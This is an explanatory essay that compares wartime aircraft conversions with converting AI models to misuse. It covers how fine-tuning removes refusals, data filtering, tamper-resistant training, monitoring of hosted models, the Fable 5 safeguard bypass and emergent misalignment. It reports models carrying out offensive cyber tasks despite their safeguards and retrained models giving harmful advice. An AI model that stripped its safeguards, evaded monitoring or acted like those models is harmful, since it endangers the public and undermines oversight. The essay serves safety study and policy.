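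The trial made the work easier in some ways than it would be for a criminal. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, and they did not ask anyone to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. But the participants could work only four hours a day and had no human teacher. Both studies used models from mid-2025. Newer models make fewer factual mistakes, so they would probably help more with choosing materials and planning, but they cannot give a beginner manual skill.

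Trained biologists already have the skills that the beginners lacked. They can recognise a wrong answer, so they may gain more from AI than beginners do, but there are far fewer of them. Robots could eventually make manual skill less important. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes tests of AI agents in which a laboratory robot followed instructions written by a model and assembled a piece of DNA correctly. This was done in a working laboratory, and an attacker would need access to similar equipment and materials.

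## Restrictions meant to prevent conversion, and how firmly they hold

A fighter's limits were physical. A P-47 could not have lifted a 12,000 lb Tallboy bomb, so no rule against carrying one was needed. Refusal training, by contrast, teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves the ability to fulfill them in its weights, so anyone who removes the refusals gets that ability without having to build it.

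AI developers have therefore looked for restrictions that work more like a weak engine than an order. They can keep knowledge out of a model, or train it so that later changes fail. If they host the model themselves, they can also watch how people use it.

### German civil aircraft in the 1920s

After the First World War, the Allies tried to impose physical limits on all of Germany's aircraft. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have an air force, and for a time the Allies stopped it from building any aircraft. Vocke (1981), in *Zulassung und Kennzeichnung der deutschen Zivilflugzeuge 1914-1934*, describes how the Allies threatened in May 1921 to occupy the Ruhr unless Germany accepted several demands, including a binding definition of a civil aircraft. The definition followed in April 1922 and mainly limited engine power. Hansard (1923) also lists limits on ceiling, speed, fuel capacity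 and useful load. According to Papers Past's *German Manufacture*, a newspaper report of March 1922, any aircraft that exceeded the limits would count as military and the Germans would have to destroy it.

A bomber needs all these qualities, but so does a good airliner. In another report in Papers Past, the director of the German manufacturers' association protested that there was no sharp distinction between military and civil aircraft, and that the rules would prevent experiments in safer flying.

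Manufacturers found ways around the limits. In 1924 Junkers developed a three-engined airliner, the G 24, that was too powerful under the rules. Vocke reports that the company got approval for weaker versions by calling them the G 23, although only the version with three Junkers L 2 engines would have made money. It then flew the stronger aircraft on German routes under Swiss and Swedish registration. The German government had already paid manufacturers to open factories abroad, where the rules did not apply. Junkers's Swedish factory built 23 K 30s, a military version of the G 24.

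The limits lapsed in May 1926, though Germany still could not build military aircraft. (Vocke dates the agreement to 2 May, while UK Parliament's *Protocol constituting an Agreement for the application of Article 198* (1926) dates it to 7 May.) Designers could now make transports as powerful as they liked. The three-engined Junkers Ju 52, which first flew in 1932, carried passengers for the airline Luft Hansa. The Luftwaffe armed others with bombs and guns while it waited for purpose-built bombers, and German crews used them in the Spanish Civil War, including at Guernica in April 1937. The Ju 52 was slow, and the Luftwaffe soon replaced it with faster bombers such as the Heinkel 111.

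While the rules lasted, they kept German airlines from openly flying their best aircraft at home, but did much less to stop German companies from learning how to build such aircraft.

### Refusal training

Developers teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests until a refusal is the most probable answer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes research that describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain in place.

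A model may refuse an ordinary user's harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A nurse may ask about overdoses, for example, and a security engineer may need to reproduce an attack to stop it. A developer can train the model to refuse fewer of these requests, but it will then probably answer more harmful ones too.

A model's safeguards are easy to remove, as researchers found with gpt-oss, and some models comply with harmful requests without any retraining. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations during official tests.

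People can also weaken refusals by accident. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open-weight models on two collections of ordinary questions and answers, each with 14,624 pairs and no safety-related questions. They then gave the models 440 requests that a safe model should refuse, on subjects such as hate speech, crime and unqualified medical advice.

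The researchers trained each model on each collection five times, changing only the random numbers used in training. In every case the fine-tuned models fulfilled substantially more of the unsafe requests than the originals. The size of the effect was hard to predict. After four passes through the same data, one copy of the smaller model fulfilled 73 per cent of the requests and another 82 per cent.

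To find the cause, Fraser and colleagues had the smaller model answer the harmless questions itself and then trained it on its own answers. This did far less damage, so the main problem seems to be unfamiliar content or style in the new data rather than fine-tuning itself. Changing the weights to fit new answers probably disturbs the earlier changes that produced the refusals.

These figures overstate the danger somewhat, because some requests counted as "fulfilled" produced nothing harmful. One model answered a request for hate speech with essentially harmless text. The models were also small, although other researchers had seen the same effect in the larger hosted model GPT-3.5 Turbo. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service could easily deploy a less safe model without knowing it. Checking the training data for harmful examples would not reveal the problem, because the data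 would not contain any.

### Deep Ignorance: leaving the knowledge out

Data filtering is meant to create something closer to a physical limit. To test it, O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They trained one model on unfiltered text and removed documents on subjects related to biological weapons from the training data for the others.

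Their filter began with a list of technical terms. Any document containing at least two of them, about one in twelve, went to a small language model, which judged whether it was hazardous. A strict version of the filter skipped this check and discarded every document that contained at least two of the terms. A milder version used the check only in the last stage of training, where it cut the share of documents discarded from 9.4 to 5 per cent. Filtering took 80 Nvidia H100 chips about a day and a half, which would cost $6,000 to $12,000 at $2 to $4 per chip-hour. The checking model used less than 1 per cent as much computation as the training.

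The researchers tested the filtered models with questions about knowledge that is harmless in itself but useful for biological weapons. The original multiple-choice test was a poor measure, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also used a harder format in which the model could not compare the answers side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format.

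O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the filtered models on 24,453 documents about it. Two passes through the collection came to 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps, each step being one adjustment of the weights. The models still showed substantial resistance afterward. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had generally failed within a few hundred steps.

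This retraining was small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or less than $140 at $4 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to do it could cheaply continue for longer, but they expect the data to be a bigger obstacle. An earlier team had spent more than $200,000 on the documents and test questions, which were fairly harmless. O'Brien and colleagues think good retraining data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help.

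Researchers found it much easier to restore the viral data excluded from protein models, but the amount of retraining may explain part of the difference. O'Brien and colleagues retrained on only about 0.06 per cent as much data as the original training used, and longer retraining might have had more effect.

Filtering caused no measurable loss of ability in tests of common sense, reading and 53 academic and professional subjects outside biology. It would mainly disadvantage people who want help with the filtered subjects, including doctors and vaccine researchers. The strict filter must also have discarded many harmless documents that contained two of the listed terms. O'Brien and colleagues accept that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss. Their models were also weaker than others of the same size, so the experiment does not show how much the filter would weaken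 a leading model.

### Text supplied at the time of use

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the relevant summary came before each question. A scaffold with a search tool could supply such text automatically. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same tool could find the text without the model, so the model would add less than one that already had the knowledge. It could still help someone who found the right paper but could not understand it.

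Circuit breaking, a form of training applied to a finished model, had the opposite strengths. It scrambles the model's internal activations when the text concerns a forbidden subject, so it can disrupt the model's processing of even a passage the user has just supplied.

| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | Held | Soon failed |
| Retraining on the missing subjects | Held for 10,000 steps | Failed much sooner |
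| Answer supplied with the question | Failed | Held |
| Retraining, with the answer supplied | Failed | Failed |

The two methods worked better together than either did alone, but no model withstood retraining combined with supplied text. Teaching models false information about the dangerous subjects gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because the false documents made them more familiar with biology in general.

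Filtering seems to work better against some dangers than others. Other researchers who removed toxic and abusive text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but less well for general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which a model can pick up from almost any text.

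### Kimi K3.1 Pro: filtering a skill that keeps improving

Hacking is harder to filter than virology because so much of it is ordinary programming. Moonshot AI tried to filter it from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that it announced in October 2026. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company had seen the model's hacking ability rise as training continued, and traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks. Moonshot removed both but kept the general programming tasks.

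It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model had three attempts at each task and had to make the software run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
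| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Filtering out the material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the new model still gained 47.7 points over its predecessor, compared with the 57.2 it would have gained without filtering, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement.

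That fraction may be a little unfair to the filter, because scores bunch together near the top of a test. The odds of success avoid some of this problem:

odds = share of tasks solved ÷ share failed

The odds of success were 0.5 for K3, 4.3 for the released model and 9.5 for the version without the filter. By this measure, the filter more than halved the model's odds, but they were still more than eight times K3's.

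The cut can also be expressed as a delay. Moonshot released the two models about three months apart. If hacking ability rose steadily between the releases, 9.5 points was worth about two weeks of progress, or three to four weeks if the odds grew at a constant rate. This estimate is crude because a company does not improve its models evenly from week to week, but it suggests that a filter like this one sets a model back by a few weeks, which is less than the progress made through general training between releases.

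The effect was modest partly because Moonshot started late. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, so cutting the later material could not remove what K3 had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their text from the beginning. A stronger test would be to train a large model from scratch without security material, but this would be expensive, and the model would still learn to program. That skill would help it find flaws in code, which partly depends on reading the code closely and working out what it does in unusual conditions.

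Filtering therefore becomes less useful as models get better at working things out for themselves. A model may have no way to derive an obscure fact about a virus, but one that lacks examples of attacks on a program can read the program, try something and learn from the result. Better general ability probably also helps a model use text supplied to it, which would widen the gap that O'Brien and colleagues found in their filtered models. Filtering still has some use, and it appears to have done little harm to K3.1 Pro's ordinary programming. The model scored 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, less than a point behind the hosted model Claude Opus 5.5.

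Deleting the material is most likely to hinder people who defend software, because they look for the same flaws as attackers. Moonshot itself argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect old programs that few specialists examine, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that are better at hacking than any existing AI. It says K3.1 Pro is still behind hosted models that have been public for at least three months. The release was acceptable by that standard, but the standard allows more capable releases whenever a hosted model improves. Under it, a hosted model and a downloadable one also count as equally dangerous if they have the same score. TechInformed notes that testers had switched off the extra safeguards around the American hosted models they compared with Kimi K3, while the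 public versions have them switched on. Nobody can put the same safeguards around every downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

Governments may also impose limits. A week before the announcement, China proposed banning the export of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. Like the Allies in 1922, Chinese officials will have to distinguish a dangerous capability from a similar commercial one.

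### Training meant to resist later change

Some researchers accept that dangerous knowledge will remain in the weights and try to make the model hard to retrain. One approach simulates malicious fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack fails. Another aims to make malicious fine-tuning ruin the model.

In an example of the second approach, *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) train a model to answer harmful requests with good answers to unrelated questions. A question about killing someone might produce instructions for making coffee. Later fine-tuning the model to give harmful answers requires making these good answers less probable, which also damages its ability to give good answers in general and leaves it too incompetent to help with anything. Chen and colleagues report that harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's general ability intact.

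With this protection, an ordinary user whose innocent question resembles a harmful one may get a fluent answer about coffee and no explanation. After a refusal, they would at least know to rephrase the question or look elsewhere. The simulated-attack method can have worse drawbacks. O'Brien and colleagues decided against testing one well-known version because it was delicate and needed a lot of computation, and because earlier studies had found that it made models less fluent and less capable in unrelated subjects. Those studies also found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly.

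The attacker has an advantage because the developer must choose a defence before releasing the model and cannot change it afterwards. An attacker who ruins one copy can reload the original weights and try again with different data or a different method. A model designed to damage itself when retrained therefore only delays the attacker. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that current defences against retraining leave harmful knowledge in the model and that attackers can get round them using few resources.

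### Monitoring hosted models

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can screen requests before they reach the model, screen answers before they reach the user, and close accounts, so the model itself does not need to resist every attack. If the screening fails, the company can improve it the same day for every customer.

Monitoring also covers conversions that don't change the model's weights. Claude's refusal training did not stop the 2025 espionage campaign, but Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected it, because many requests together can reveal a purpose that no single request does.

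Ordinary users give up some privacy, since the provider's software, and sometimes its staff, may examine what they write. They also risk false alarms, because misuse is rare. Suppose that 100 of a provider's million customers are criminals, and that its monitor flags 95 per cent of the criminals and 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 95 criminals and 9,999 innocent people:

share of flagged customers who are criminals = 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

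The provider cannot reasonably ban everyone on that list. It has to check more slowly and carefully or wait for stronger evidence, which gives an attacker more time. The numbers are invented, but any monitor that looks for rare behaviour has this problem. A provider can reduce false alarms by flagging only the most suspicious activity, but it will then miss more criminals.

Screening also misses some attacks. O'Brien and colleagues expect it to reduce the success rate of attempts to get round a model's safeguards, but not to zero. Stolen login details make an attacker look like a legitimate customer, at least at first, and the French-speaking activist used them for a month. People whose accounts are closed can open new ones or run an open-weight model on their own computers, where the provider can't monitor them. Junkers similarly escaped the German rules by registering its airliners in Sweden.

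Hosting lets a developer turn the main weakness of filtering into an advantage. Because a filtered model can still use text that someone gives it, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could connect it to a database of hazardous biology only for customers it trusts, such as a vaccine laboratory. The provider would still have to decide whom to trust and protect the database from theft.

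## Undoing a conversion

Undoing a conversion can mean restoring the original, which the person who made the change may want, or stopping the new use, which somebody else may want. Even after the new use ends, the aircraft or model may be worse than it was before the conversion.

### From bomber back to fighter

A fighter-bomber pilot who met enemy aircraft could drop his bombs and fight, but he then had none left for the target. Enemy fighters could therefore stop an attack without shooting anyone down, by making the pilots drop their bombs early.

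The racks slowed the aircraft a little until someone took them off, which ordinary ground crews could do if the racks came in a field kit. Missing guns were a bigger problem. A pilot in an Fw 190G, the long-range version, usually still had only two guns after dropping his bomb and fuel tanks. History of War lists a kit, the G-3/R1, that added two cannon under each wing, for a total of six guns. But the crew had to fit the extra guns before take-off, and the cannon presumably took up space needed for tanks or bombs.

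Armour was harder to remove than a bomb rack, because Focke-Wulf fitted the F series' extra plates at the factory and adjusted the undercarriage for the weight. A workshop could presumably have removed the plates, since one had turned a damaged A-7 fighter into an F-8, but a squadron could not do it between flights.

Pilots took longest to change back. Frank Liesendahl's squadron spent three months learning to bomb ships from low level, time its pilots could have spent practising air combat. They would still lack that practice after a ground crew had removed the bomb racks from their aircraft. A shortage of trained pilots also delayed the Me 262 fighter units after Hitler withdrew his order to use the jets as bombers.

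### Göring's order of September 1940

On 2 September 1940 Hermann Göring ordered one squadron in each Bf 109 group to become fighter-bombers and attack the British aircraft industry and other industrial targets. This took about a third of the Bf 109s away from air combat. Cancelling the order would have increased the number of Bf 109s available as fighters by half:

fighters after cancelling ÷ fighters before = 1 ÷ (1 − ⅓) = 1.5

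German fighter-bombers flew 428 sorties against Britain that September, including 264 against London. They flew far more in October, in raids that were inaccurate. Göring could have cancelled the order at any time, but that would not have brought back the fuel and aircraft the Luftwaffe had already lost, or the sorties it could have used to escort its bombers.

The raids dwindled over the winter, partly because of the weather and partly because the Luftwaffe needed its Bf 109s more urgently against British fighters over France.

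### The suspension of Fable 5

Someone who has converted an AI model can usually undo the conversion by loading the old weights or closing the scaffold. Anyone else who wants to stop the new use needs some control over the model. The developer of a hosted model has that control, and in June 2026 the US government made Anthropic use it.

Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organisations for defending software.

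Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order applied even to foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

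Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. In a small conversion that used only instructions, they had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Anthropic complied but objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" because of one narrow finding. It said many weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could also write the same demonstration. If so, suspending Fable did little to stop anyone from using this technique.

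Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter. According to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), the government feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards. That fear was reasonable even if the Amazon finding was minor, because a broader bypass of Fable could have given the public much of what Anthropic had reserved for Mythos users. Anthropic said that nobody had yet found such a bypass but that someone probably would eventually.

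On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a group of American organisations (more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns. Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order.

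Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and Anthropic's software sent the blocked requests to an older model. The classifier also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable future models, so that officials could test them before release.

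The suspension was quick and complete, but it was a blunt response to one bypass. Hundreds of millions of people lost access, including programmers who used Fable to fix flaws. It also could not erase anything users had already saved, so attackers kept any working programs they had got from Fable before the suspension.

### Copies that nobody can recall

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, it could have shut down its own service but not other people's copies. Özcan and colleagues point out that people can copy and redistribute published weights indefinitely. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, had more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025. It can delete a model from its site, but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded it.

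Licences are difficult to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used them for Chinese military purposes. A developer also cannot add a safeguard like Anthropic's new classifier to copies that people run themselves.

Copying is also extremely cheap. The size of a model's file is roughly:

file size = number of weights × storage per weight

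The 120 billion weights of gpt-oss-120b take up about 60 gigabytes when stored at half a byte each, a common size for compressed models. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy the file in eight minutes, and it fits on an ordinary laptop's drive.

Aircraft costs rose with every aircraft. For *n* aircraft or *n* copies of a model:

cost of fighter-bombers = *n* × (aircraft + racks + pilot + fuel)

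cost of converted models = retraining + *n* × (copying + computing)

At fiscal 1944 prices, a thousand P-47s cost about $86 million, excluding pilot training and fuel. If someone spends $1,000 retraining a model and a thousand people download it, the retraining costs a dollar per copy.

Each user still has to pay for computing, much as an air force had to buy fuel for every sortie. An article in Geopolitical Monitor contrasts AI models with nuclear technology, which governments can track through its physical supply chain, but notes that they can also monitor the servers and chips that run AI. Such monitoring might restrict a large operation, but it would do little to stop a criminal who needs only one computer or rents a few hours on someone else's.

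A developer keeps control of a hosted model only while its weights stay secret. If a thief copied them from the developer's computers, the copy would be as hard to recall as an open-weight model.

### Side effects of narrow retraining

A bomb rack slowed an aircraft but did not affect its radio, whereas retraining a model for one task can change how it behaves in seemingly unrelated ones.

In 2025 Jan Betley and other researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The examples contained only programming, but the retrained model also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

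*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same result with 6,000 examples of insecure code. Training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and personal finance had an even stronger effect. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The side effect could therefore be a nuisance even to a criminal, who would not want bad advice from his own assistant.

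The OpenAI researchers think a model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. In their account, narrow harmful training makes a malicious character's answers more probable, which also brings out that character's other habits. They found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better.

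*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes this explanation. It reports that retrained models behave worst on prompts that the original model represents as similar to the harmful training data. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average correlation between distance from that data and bad behaviour was −0.73. By this account, a developer could predict much of the damage in advance.

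The effect is also far from universal. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code, to separate this effect from the general damage that any fine-tuning can do. They had the models complete 240 unfinished sentences. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became clearly worse in both training runs. Three others became worse in one run. The gpt-oss models were not among these five.

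Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learned the narrow task before the wider damage appeared. In five of the seven runs that caused the damage, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the new skill. This helps companies adapting a model for ordinary work, but someone converting a model to harmful use could also stop early, so side effects are not a reliable safeguard.

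These results may understate the problem for other kinds of data, because bad advice had a stronger effect than insecure code in OpenAI's experiments. But the eight questions that made the original discovery famous exaggerated the problem. Betley's team chose them because they produced interesting answers. GPT-4o misbehaved on about 20 per cent of attempts at those questions, compared with 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

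### Repairing a retrained model

Repairing a model matters mainly to people who received only the altered version, or who want to keep the model's new skill without its side effects.

OpenAI's researchers took the version of GPT-4o that they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on 120 examples of secure code. Misbehaviour on their main test fell to 0.1 per cent, which was a single doubtful answer. With 120 examples of correct health advice instead, it fell to 0.5 per cent. However, the model repaired with health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. The health advice had largely removed the misbehaviour outside coding, but it had undone less of the original conversion. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour also remained slightly above their original level.

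*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that such quick repairs are typical. The researchers trained a model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and it resisted the second round of risky ones. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the repaired model could go wrong again. A repair that depends on answer length is not very reliable, but the researchers worked mainly with one model and one set of data, so their result does not overturn OpenAI's.

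A repaired model can also pass the usual tests but still misbehave in particular situations. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested this by changing the questions to resemble the harmful training data. One version of GPT-4o was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It answered normally when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but gave harmful answers 8.7 per cent of the time when the user was on a fishing trip.

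Mixing insecure code with good examples hid the problem in the same way. Training on good examples afterwards reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The table shows the share of GPT-4o's answers that were harmful.

| Training | Ordinary questions | Same questions, with answers requested in the form of code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-fifth insecure code, four-fifths good examples | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
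| Insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | Near zero | 0.41% |

The 0.41 per cent rate is small, but the original model gave no harmful answers to these questions in either form. A service handling a million similar requests would produce about 4,100 harmful answers, and its developer might never see one in ordinary testing.

Testing for only one kind of harm has a similar weakness. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open-weight models trained on 13 sets of harmful data and measures eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. Two models with the same overall score could misbehave in quite different ways. A low score after repair is therefore better evidence if the tests cover several kinds of behaviour and include questions similar to the harmful training data. Someone who receives a repaired model has to check it by asking it questions, since they can't look at the repair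 as a mechanic could look at a fighter's refitted guns.
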